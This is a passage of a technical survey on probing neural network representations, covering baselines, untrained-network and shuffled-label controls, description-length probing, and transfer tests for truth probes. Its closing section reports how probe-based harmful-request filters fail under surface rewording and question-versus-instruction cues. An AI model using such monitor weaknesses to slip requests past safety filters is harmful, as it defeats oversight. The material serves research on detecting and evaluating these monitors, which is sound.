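Here $R^2_O$ comes from length alone, $R^2_{O,H}$ comes from length and the probe's prediction together, and $r_{\text{partial}}$ is the length-controlled correlation. In the rankings, length explains 0.810² = 0.656 of the variance and the smaller Qwen3 probe explains 0.768² = 0.590, so subtraction gives −0.066. Adding the same probe to length, however, raises the explained variance by 0.344 × 0.399² = 0.055. For MiniLM, subtraction gives 0.028, while the combined regression gives a gain of 0.083. These results are real-data examples of the problem that Hewitt and colleagues described.

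Two annotators' counts for the same sentence had a correlation of 0.735. Li and colleagues treat this as a ceiling and conclude that the probe matches human agreement. But the figure reflects both annotators' errors, whereas the probe is compared with only one vetted annotation. If annotators' errors are independent and equally large, a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.735} \approx 0.86$ with each annotator. MiniLM's 0.827 can therefore exceed 0.735 even if the probe is no better than people at counting propositions.

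Sentence length is also a fairly weak baseline. Commas, conjunctions and words like "who" often introduce a new proposition, and sentences of equal length can contain different numbers of these markers. The results show that the embeddings contain information about propositions beyond sentence length. But the study did not fit a regression to the words themselves, so some of that information may still come from simple features of the text.

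The probes undercounted in long sentences. In sentences of at least 36 tokens, which contained 8.1 propositions on average, MiniLM's predictions were too low by 0.69 and those of the larger Qwen3 model by 0.97. In the longest tenth of sentences, the shortfalls were 1.53 and 2.27. For sentences with eleven or more propositions, predictions averaged only 9.1–9.5.

Regression probably explains some of the shortfall at high counts, because its predictions usually vary less than the quantity it predicts. This does not explain why the shortfall also appears when sentences are grouped by length, which the embedding presumably encodes. Embeddings may become less sensitive to additional content as sentences grow. The probe still did much better than token count on the long sentences, with a correlation of 0.72 against 0.46. For the 61% of test sentences that contained a quantifier or a numeral, MiniLM's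 average error was almost zero, though the target was still the number of propositions, not quantifiers.

### How a retracted pilot memorized its labels

Li and colleagues first ran a pilot on 48 sentences, and later retracted its regression results. They had fitted the probe to 47 sentences at a time and predicted the count for the one left out. But they had already used all 48 sentences to whiten the embeddings, which means centring them and rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. The embeddings had far more coordinates than there were sentences, so a probe could fit the 47 labels exactly.

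Li and colleagues found that in this situation the prediction for the held-out sentence approaches its own label. A small calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose three sentences contain 2, 3 and 7 propositions. The mean is 4, so the centred labels are −2, −1 and 3. Centre the embeddings as well, so that $v_1 + v_2 + v_3 = 0$. Now hold out the third sentence and fit a probe $w$ to the other two, with $w^\top v_1 = -2$ and $w^\top v_2 = -1$. Its prediction for the third is

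$$w^\top v_3 = -w^\top v_1 - w^\top v_2 = 2 + 1 = 3,$$

which is exactly right. The embeddings could have been random numbers. The held-out sentence helped to determine both means, and between them the means give away its label.

A ridge penalty normally discourages such exact fits, but after whitening it shrinks all the held-out predictions in this example by the same factor, which leaves their correlation with the labels perfect. The pilot's correlations were well below 1, so its leak must have been less complete.

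The error was hard to notice because the results looked plausible. The pilot gave length-controlled correlations of 0.14 for the old encoder and 0.58 for a modern one, and whitening appeared to raise the modern encoder's score from 0.44 to 0.58. With thousands of training sentences and whitening fitted only to those, the old encoder had the highest length-controlled correlation of the three, and whitening lowered the larger Qwen3 model's correlation from 0.455 to 0.348.

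### A character-count floor for quantifiers

For the quantifier probe of Purgał and colleagues, which was right for 94% of formulas, the floor can be worked out by hand. In ordinary first-order TPTP formulas, every quantifier is followed by a list of variables in square brackets and then a colon, as in `![D]:`, and colons have no other use. If $T(x)$ is the number of quantifier symbols in formula $x$ and $c(x)$ the number of colons, then

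$$T(x) = c(x).$$

A linear regression on character counts can predict $T$ without error by giving the colon a weight of 1 and every other character a weight of 0. The character counts therefore explain all the variance in $T$, so the floor is 1. The ceiling is also 1, so the headroom is zero, and the normalized score is undefined because its denominator is zero. Conditional probing cannot find a gain either, because the baseline is already perfect. The probe's accuracy is 94%, six points below the 100% achieved by counting colons.

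A weaker baseline would make the probe look much better. Suppose that a quantifier probe has an $R^2$ of 0.90 and that formula length alone gives 0.60. The probe then recovers (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 75% of the headroom, which would look like strong evidence. Adding the number of colons to the baseline raises its $R^2$ to 1, which leaves no headroom. If estimation error put this baseline at 0.99 instead, the normalized score would be −9. When there is no obvious single baseline, Garg recommends reporting a series of increasingly rich ones so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

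Counting the variables that the quantifiers bind would be a harder test. `![X,Y]: p(X)` binds two variables, while `![X]: p(X,Y)` binds one and leaves `Y` free. The two formulas contain the same characters in a different order, so any predictor based on character counts must give both the same answer. A probe can tell them apart only if the representation preserves whether the comma was inside the square brackets.

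## Comparison with untrained networks and random labels

Unlike a baseline built from the text, two other controls keep the network but make part of the experiment random. Researchers can replace the trained weights with random ones to measure how much of the property a probe can read from an untrained network. They can also replace the true labels with random ones to measure how much the probe can learn by itself.

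A probe can pass one of these controls and fail the other. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which follows Pythia language models through training, includes probes for comparisons between two numbers. These probes scored below 0.56 when fitted to shuffled labels, so their scores on the true labels did not come simply from fitting noise. But with the true labels, they already scored 0.86–0.89 on the untrained models. The fitting and test sets shared individual numbers, though no pairs, and the probe could learn a value for each number from its token.

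### Early results with random weights

Conneau and colleagues included an untrained version of each of their sentence encoders. The best untrained encoder was a bidirectional LSTM that kept the largest value of each coordinate across all the words in the sentence. The table shows its accuracy alongside that of the same LSTM after training on English–French translation, and that of a plain average of the word vectors both versions took as input.

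| Probing test | Averaged word vectors | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Number of the subject | 82.1% | 85.8% | 90.3% |
| Depth of the parse tree | 37.1% | 46.2% | 51.7% |
| Have two neighbouring words been swapped? | 50.8% | 70.6% | 73.7% |
| Has one word been replaced? | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% |

For tense, neither the LSTM nor its training made much difference. In 95% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so an average of the word vectors was enough to identify it. Spotting a replaced word depended on the LSTM but not on its training, and Conneau and colleagues could not fully explain why. The architecture also affects how much training seems to add. On a test of the sentence's main constituents, training on translation raised the LSTM's score by 10 points and a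 convolutional encoder's by 30.

These encoders were only partly untrained, because their fastText word vectors had been learned from a large body of text. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, randomised the word vectors too. They probed LSTMs for 45 parts of speech and for 1,327 "supertags", which describe a word's grammatical role in detail. When the probe was trained on all the labelled sentences, the untrained LSTM scored only 3 points below the best language model on parts of speech and 8 points below it on supertags. With 1% of the sentences, the untrained LSTM scored below every trained model, and even below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag.

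Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising which tags went with which combinations of neighbouring words. To check, they trained probes to predict the neighbouring words themselves, and these did better on the untrained LSTM than on any trained one. The random weights had left the words easy to read, so with many labelled examples the probe could memorise the tags that went with them. This fits the random-features result described earlier, in which a wide enough random layer makes many properties linearly readable. But probes on untrained networks do not always do so well. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), probes for properties of permutations had an average $R^2$ of only 0.215 on untrained transformers.

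### Testing against many random networks

One untrained network might score unusually high or low by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore proposes testing whether a trained network's score differs significantly from the scores of many untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing thousands of spots at once.

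The test for probes works as follows. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the probe's score on the trained network. Draw $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights, fit a new probe to each in exactly the same way, and call their scores $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If training made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw from the same collection, and its score would be equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$. That is why 1 is added to both the numerator and the denominator. With 100 random networks, of which four match or beat the trained one, $\hat p$ is 5/101, or just under 0.05. The smallest possible value is 1/101 with 100 random networks and 1/2 with only one.

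*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to BERT with 100 random networks. The first probes were trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the average representation of each of 1,000 sentences. At every layer, the probe on the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish its results from those of the random networks. Adding "terrible" to a sentence changes the average even when the word vectors are random, so a probe can presumably learn the sentiment of common words from its labels. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so the test might have detected it with a larger sample.

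For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers scored significantly above the random networks. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is available in the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers.

The last test reran Gurnee and Tegmark's place-name experiment on a smaller model, Pythia-160m. This time the random networks kept the trained token embeddings and had random weights only in the transformer blocks above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which random blocks lowered to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored higher than the random networks by about 25 times the standard deviation among those networks.

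The paper takes this as confirmation that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. I think the test is too easy for that conclusion. Random blocks damage the information, so trained blocks that passed the embeddings along unchanged would still score 0.45 and beat the random ones. The embeddings' own score is the better comparison, and the paper describes the trained layers' improvement over it as slight. The gap of 25 standard deviations is also weak evidence of a large effect, since random networks of this kind may all score nearly the same. Garg's spelling baseline reached 0.61 on the same places, so a model can pass this test without outscoring a baseline that uses only spelling.

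Which weights to randomise therefore depends on the claim. Randomising everything tests whether training contributed at all, and randomising the blocks tests whether the trained blocks contributed more than random blocks would. The paper also suggests partly trained networks, shuffled labels and random rotations of the representation. However, rotations can test only claims about individual coordinates. They are no use for testing a ridge regression, because if $Q$ is a rotation, then $(Qw)^\top(Qh) = w^\top h$ and $\lVert Qw\rVert = \lVert w\rVert$, so the rotated representation has a probe with the same predictions and the same penalty.

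### A molecule generator that training hardly changed

A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by combining purchasable ingredients through known chemical reactions. Its training rewarded molecules with a high drug-likeness score, computed from properties such as size and polarity. They ran 32,054 molecules through the network and fitted linear probes for eleven properties, including drug-likeness.

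Many of the probes scored highly. The probe for molecular size had an $R^2$ of 0.996, and the one for the presence of a halogen was perfect. With shuffled labels, the yes-or-no probes did no better than chance. For drug-likeness, $R^2$ was 0.586.

The researchers then repeated the procedure on the same 2.9-million-parameter architecture with random weights. The untrained network scored 0.581 on drug-likeness. Across all eleven properties, the largest gain from training was 0.036, for the molecule's flexibility, and the untrained network did slightly better on size and weight. Drug-likeness was the quantity that training had rewarded, so it was more likely than most properties to become easier to read from the network.

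This tie shows that training was unnecessary for making the properties decodable. All eleven can be computed from a molecule's atoms and bonds, which are the network's input, and a random network can preserve that input well. The tie does not mean that the network lacks chemical information, and the trained network might still use the properties in a way that the untrained one does not. The trained network generates molecules with high rewards and the untrained one cannot, so training changed something that these probes do not detect.

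The same reasoning would apply to the formula encoders of Purgał and colleagues. If an untrained copy of their convolutional network also gave 85% on connectives, the trained embeddings would still encode the connectives, but convolution and pooling would be enough to explain why.

A S and colleagues used only one set of random weights, so their margin of error for the untrained score, 0.016, reflects variation between data splits, not between random networks. They also compared the trained embeddings with a baseline of simple chemical descriptors. On a random split, the baseline scored higher than the embeddings on drug-likeness, at 0.612. On test molecules whose core structures did not occur in the fitting data, it dropped to 0.568, while the embeddings' score hardly changed. The researchers did not test the untrained network on that split, but they expect its score would have held up as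 well, so the embeddings' stability is not good evidence that they learned chemistry from training.

### Semantic roles in small language models

In other cases, the trained network does better than the untrained one. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) tested whether language models represent who did what to whom. For example, given the question "Who took a walk?" and the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park", the correct answer is "the dog". Two linear functions scored each word as the possible start or end of the answer, and an F1 score measured the overlap between the chosen words and the correct ones.

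The researchers trained four transformers on Wikipedia articles, then froze the blocks. In the main experiment, they left the token embeddings trainable because a marker separated the question from the sentence, and the models had not been trained on that use of it. The random baseline had the same trainable parts, but its blocks were random. In a stricter version, only the marker's embedding could change. All scores are averages over five runs.

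| Parameters in the blocks | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings trainable, random blocks | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Embeddings trainable, pretrained blocks | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Only the marker trainable, random model | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Only the marker trainable, pretrained model | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |

In the main experiment, pretraining added 12–19 points. When the embeddings were held fixed, which is much closer to an ordinary probe, the difference ranged from −0.5 to 3.6 points and was statistically significant only for the two larger models. Most of the original advantage therefore came from how well the pretrained blocks worked once the embeddings had adapted to the task. That is also an effect of pretraining, but it does not show that the information was already readable in the frozen network.

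Griffiths and Musolesi suspect that a single trainable marker carries too little information in the smallest models. If so, the strict version would underestimate what those models represent. Even so, the results from the larger models are reasonable evidence that training made semantic roles easier to decode, though by a few points rather than nineteen.

Both outcomes can occur in the same network. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) probed a model that receives numbers as digits, including numbers in base 8. The remainder after dividing such a number by 8 is its last digit, and probes could read remainders like this from the raw digits and from an untrained encoder. But the leading digit of a function of the input, which depends on several input digits, was easier to read from the trained encoder. It kept getting easier to read long after the model had learned its task.

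### Control tasks and selectivity

Comparison with an untrained network does not show whether the probe itself learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with tasks that only the probe could have learned. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, with common tags more likely. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", every "dog" is labeled an adverb, both in the sentences used to train the probe and in those used to test it.

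No network could have learned these random tags from ordinary text. A probe can get them right on new sentences only by recognising each word from its representation and memorising the word's tag. It can't do this for words missing from its fitting data, which limits its accuracy on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the true tags minus its accuracy on the random tags. The table shows their results for the first layer of the language model ELMo.

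| Probe | True tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform equally well on the true tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise arbitrary tags for almost the whole vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo had sorted words by part of speech. Using fewer hidden units reliably helped restrain such probes, while dropout, a common method that switches off random units during fitting, did not.

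Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its task but does not prove that it did. An untrained network's representation may also group words in a useful way, so high selectivity does not show that training mattered.

Selectivity also depends on the representation being probed. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer reached 96.6% accuracy on the true tags, slightly lower than on the first layer, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). The random tags were harder to learn from the second layer, presumably because individual words were harder to recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a control score is due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had indicated the opposite. Although representations do not contain the random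 tags, they do contain the identity of the word, which is most of what a probe needs to look up its tag.

### What shuffled labels can detect

Many recent studies use a simpler control, shuffling the true labels among the inputs. *Inside the Loop* (2026), for example, subtracts a probe's accuracy on shuffled labels from its accuracy on the real ones, calls the result selectivity, and adds an untrained model as a separate control. This differs from Hewitt and Liang's test, in which the random tags follow a rule that also holds in new sentences. With fully shuffled labels there is no rule to learn, so even a very powerful probe will score at chance on held-out data, and subtracting its score is much the same as subtracting the chance level.

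Shuffling the labels is a good way to expose leaks between fitting and test data. In the three-sentence calculation about Li and colleagues' retracted pilot, shuffled labels would have given results as good as the real labels did, making the error obvious.

Shuffling labels only among examples that share a feature can test whether that feature alone explains a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help when it is copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves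 the link between position and success but breaks any other. All 50 probes beat this second control, by an average AUC of 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B, so position alone cannot explain their success.

A control task for formulas would also need to tie its labels to something that recurs, since whole formulas rarely do. One could randomly assign one of two labels to each predicate name and give every formula the label of its first predicate. If a connective probe learned those labels nearly as well as the real ones, that would show it can memorise vocabulary.

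### Description length

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much effort was needed to achieve it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by using the probe to compress the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A confident, correct probe makes the message short, but Bob also needs the probe to decode it.

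The online code gets around this by letting both of them fit the same probe as the labels arrive. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. They both fit a probe to these labels and use it to encode the next block, then refit it to everything sent so far, and so on. The total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{i=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid h_i)},$$

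where $q_{j-1}(y_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that the probe fitted to the first $t_{j-1}$ labels gives to the correct label $y_i$, and $t_S$ is the total number of labels.

For example, the labels of eight formulas, which record whether each contains an implication, can be sent in blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 2 bits. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, these blocks take 0.64 and 0.30 bits, for a total of 2.94. A probe that learns more slowly, giving each correct label a probability of 0.5 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, needs 2 + 2 + 0.30 = 4.30 bits. Its code is longer even though the final probes are equally good.

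Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe itself. Its length is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{q_w(y_i \mid h_i)}\right].$$

Here $q_w$ is the probe with weights $w$, $\alpha$ is a distribution over those weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after fitting. The first term is the code length for the weights, which is small if they don't need to be precise, and the second is the code length for the labels.

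One experiment compared code lengths for true and random part-of-speech tags on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths are in kilobits for about 950,000 tags, which would take roughly 5,100 kilobits to encode without a probe.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (true / random tags) | Online code (true / random) | Variational code (true / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
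| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

The most telling case is layer 0, where the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the true ones, so its selectivity was negative. The true tags still had a much shorter code, because the probe needed fewer examples, or a simpler set of weights, to learn them. In layer 1, accuracy differed by less than six points between the two sets of tags, but the random tags took over five times as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov also found that code length changed little across ten versions of the probe, while accuracy was less stable.

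A short code alone does not show that training produced the regularity. To show that, one would also have to compute the code for an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman's results suggest that this code would be longer than a trained network's. Probes of their untrained LSTM needed many labels to come close to probes of the trained ones, and the online code is longer when a probe needs more labels to predict well.

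### How much data a comparison needs

The amount of data used to fit a probe can change the outcome of a comparison with an untrained network, as it did for Zhang and Bowman, so a single score for each network can mislead. Fitting the probe on both small and large labelled sets shows how easily it can extract a property, as well as whether it can eventually do so.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to calculate how many examples are enough. They start from a standard bound on how far a fitted probe's accuracy can fall short of the best probe's. If $g$ is the gap between two probes in a pilot study, they ask for enough data to bring the bound down to $g/2$, which gives

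$$n = \frac{8}{g^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal F|}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of possible probes and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. Halving the gap quadruples the data. For a gap of 0.13 and a linear probe on 768 coordinates, they recommend about 22,000 fitting examples.

That number comes from a counting mistake. The probe has 769 weights, each with $2^{32}$ possible values, and Zhu and colleagues counted $2^{32} \times 769$ possible probes. But the weights can vary independently, so there are $(2^{32})^{769}$. Correcting the count raises the recommendation to almost 8 million examples, which is far too cautious to be useful.

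Their simulations are a better guide. They drew repeated samples of test data and counted how often a significance test detected the difference between two probes, aiming for at least 80%. BERT and a version damaged by training on scrambled text differed by about 0.13, and 1,024 fitting sentences and 256 test sentences were enough to distinguish them. BERT and averaged word vectors differed by only about 0.03 on tense, and distinguishing them took 16,384 fitting sentences and 4,096 test sentences. A linear probe and a small nonlinear one differed by about 0.01 on detecting swapped words, and even 16,384 test sentences were not enough to distinguish them.

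The significance test was McNemar's, which uses only the inputs that exactly one of the two probes classifies correctly. Suppose 60 of 1,000 test formulas are classified correctly only with the trained encoder and 40 only with the untrained one. The test statistic is $(60-40)^2/(60+40) = 4$, just above the usual threshold of 3.84, so a difference of two percentage points is barely detectable. With 100 formulas and the same proportions, the statistic would be 0.4.

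## Tests on new data: whether a probe still works outside its training set

A probe trained to count quantifiers could succeed on ordinary TPTP formulas just by counting colons. Testing it on held-out formulas of the same kind would not reveal this, because their colon and quantifier counts also match. Formulas in TPTP's typed language can reveal it, because they also put a colon between a variable and its type. For example, `![X: $int]: p(X)` has one quantifier and two colons, so a probe that counts colons would output 2.

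Suppose a yes-or-no property $y$ usually agrees with another feature $s$. A probe that uses only $s$ is right whenever the two agree, so its accuracy is $P(s = y)$. If they agree on 95% of a dataset, this probe will score about 95% on any random held-out split. On a new dataset where $s$ and $y$ are unrelated, it will score 50%, and on one where they always disagree, it will score 0%. A score far below chance therefore suggests that the probe relies on a feature whose link with the property has reversed.

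In a transfer test, researchers fit a probe to one dataset and score it on another built differently. Kutluozen and colleagues did this with position probes, fitting them on one drawing style and scoring them on another. For language models, truth probes are the main success, although early results were poor.

### Truth probes that failed on negated statements

Language models are trained without labels that mark statements as true or false, but truth might still help them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a small artificial model in which truth becomes linearly decodable because true statements tend to appear with other true statements.

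In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on a language model's representations of true and false statements about several topics, then tested them on a topic left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with LLaMA 30B and got accuracies of 69–97%. They then negated some of the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover three late layers.

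| Topic | Original statements | Negated, no negated sets in the fitting data | Negated, other topic's negations in the fitting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The original probes did worse than guessing on negated facts. They had apparently learned something that stays the same when "not" reverses a statement's truth, such as whether its main words belong together. Adding negated statements about the other topic to the training data helped only a little, even though that data now also included the original versions of the test statements.

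Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that uses no truth labels. It takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and fits a probe $p$ that minimises

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The squared sum is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the other term penalises answering 0.5 to everything. At the last layer, the probe had a very low loss but an accuracy of only 55%. It gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect "not", which satisfies both terms of the loss as well as detecting truth does. Burns and colleagues normalise the two groups of representations separately to prevent this, but doing so did not work here.

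Any probe fitted to labelled statements may be detecting something other than truth. Researchers can only use statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of these are also widely believed, easy to verify and acceptable to say. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would score as well on them as a probe for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that better datasets can rule out some of these alternatives, but doubt that any dataset with reliable labels can rule out all of them.

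### Fitting a probe to statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets in which truth is not correlated with several features that usually accompany it. Each dataset uses a fixed template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "x is larger than y". They chose countries for the false city statements at the same rates as in the true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" was not especially likely to be true. Other datasets negate these statements, replace "larger" with "smaller", or join two city statements with "and" or "or".

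They probed three sizes of LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One of their probes, which they call a mass-mean probe, needs no optimisation. It takes the average representation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and that of the false ones, $\mu^-$, and uses the difference as its direction:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^- .$$

After centring the data, the probe answers "true" when $\theta^\top x$ is positive.

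A simplified version of their reasoning shows why the choice of fitting data matters so much. Suppose that the representation of a city statement is $x = t\,a + u\,b$. Here $t$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, $u$ is $+1$ if the city and the country are closely associated and $-1$ if they are not, and $a$ and $b$ are two directions. In ordinary statements $u = t$, so the mass-mean direction is $2(a+b)$. In negated statements $u = -t$, because "Paris is not in France" is false although Paris and France belong together, and the direction is $2(a-b)$. The inner product of the two directions is

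$$4\big(\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2\big).$$

A probe fitted to ordinary statements also works on negated ones if truth is a stronger feature than association. If the two features are equally strong, the directions for ordinary and negated statements are perpendicular, and the probe is useless on negated statements. If association is stronger, the probe gets negated statements wrong. Fitting the probe to equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements solves the problem, because association then has no overall correlation with truth and the direction becomes $2a$.

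Marks and Tegmark compared the direction from false to true for statements about cities with the direction for their negations in the 13B model. The two directions are opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular in middle layers, and aligned in later ones. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the directions are opposite in the 13B model but the same in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models and later layers represent more abstract properties.

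Probes transferred well when the fitting data included opposites. Those fitted to both kinds of number comparison scored over 95% on the Spanish translations in the 13B and 70B models, with each of three fitting methods. Statements comparing sixty-one with seventy-four have little in common with statements about what "nariz" means, except that both can be true or false.

The probes might still have been detecting how probable the text was, rather than whether it was true. A language model usually gives true translations a higher probability than false ones, and the correlation between probability and truth is 0.95. For negated translations the correlation is −0.89, because the model gives the correct English word a high probability even after "does not mean". Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to unrelated text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did well on ordinary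 translations, but worse than chance on datasets where probable text tends to be false. A probe that succeeds on both kinds of dataset must therefore be detecting something other than probability.

### How much of the transfer wording explains

Garg calculated baselines for these probes with classifiers that used only short sequences of words and characters. Within most of the datasets, these classifiers had an accuracy of 0.45–0.65. On the two number-comparison datasets they reached 0.97–0.99, because a statement that starts with "ninety-eight is larger than", for example, is nearly always true. High accuracy from a truth probe fitted and tested on those comparisons is therefore almost no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond wording.

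To measure transfer, Garg trained each wording classifier on the same data as the probe and tested it on the same new data. The table compares the classifiers' results with those of mass-mean probes on the two larger models.

| Fitting data | Test data | Wording floor | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
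| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top two rows, the wording classifiers are at chance and the probes are nearly perfect, so the probes can't be relying on cues in the words of the fitting data. A wording classifier fitted only on numbers would be expected to fail on Spanish, however. The probes could also be using cues that the model itself supplies, such as text probability, so the experiment with likely and unlikely endings is still needed.

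The bottom row shows a complete reversal, because a classifier that answers "true" whenever the larger number comes first gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. The 13B probe got almost all of them wrong, so it had probably learned the order of the numbers. The 70B probe scored close to chance. On negated statements about cities, the 70B probe did much worse than the 13B probe, although probes on larger models transferred better on average. The evidence for a general truth direction therefore comes mostly from probes trained on statements and their opposites.

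It is less clear why Levinstein and Herrmann had so little success when they added negated statements. Their probes were nonlinear, they used layers close to the output, and their statements were messier (one is "The hyena has a freshwater habitat"). Any of these differences could matter. *Truth is universal* later addressed the failure on negated statements with a redesigned classifier, which separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. So the probes and their data, rather than the models, probably caused at least some of the early failures.

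### Probes for harmful requests

A probe that detects harmful requests could serve as a safety filter that needs little compute, and several groups have proposed such filters after finding near-perfect accuracy on held-out data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how well these probes transfer. They ran requests through seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and fitted support vector machines to the last layer's representation of the last token. The harmless requests came from the Alpaca dataset, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the accuracy on held-out requests from these sources and on three new datasets.

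| Source of harmful requests | Held-out | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

Each new dataset contains only one class, which makes the low accuracies harder to interpret. A probe that labelled every request harmless would have 0% accuracy on HarmBench and 100% on Dolly. Low accuracy on one class can also result from a misplaced cut-off, even when the probe's direction still separates the classes. Suppose the probe's output is around 5 for harmful requests in the fitting data and around 1 for harmless ones, and the cut-off is 3. If the output is 2.5 for new harmful requests and 0.5 for new harmless ones, the direction still separates them perfectly, but the harmful ones all fall below the cut-off, so accuracy on them is zero.

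However, a shifted cut-off cannot be the whole explanation. With ForbiddenQuestions as the source, the probes on six of the seven models flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly requests than of harmful HarmBench ones. For the larger Gemma model, the shares were 10% and 0%, so a tenth of the harmless requests scored higher than every harmful one. These probes may have partly learned to tell questions from instructions, since Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench all consist mostly of instructions.

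Wang, Wei and colleagues suspected such surface patterns and ran several tests for them. In one, a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short word sequences, reached 84–100% on held-out requests from the original sources. High scores were therefore possible from wording alone, but this doesn't show that the probes relied on it. Testing the word-count classifier on the new datasets, as Garg did for truth, would have been a more direct comparison.

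The next test used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous content of harmful requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these now harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40–80% of innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

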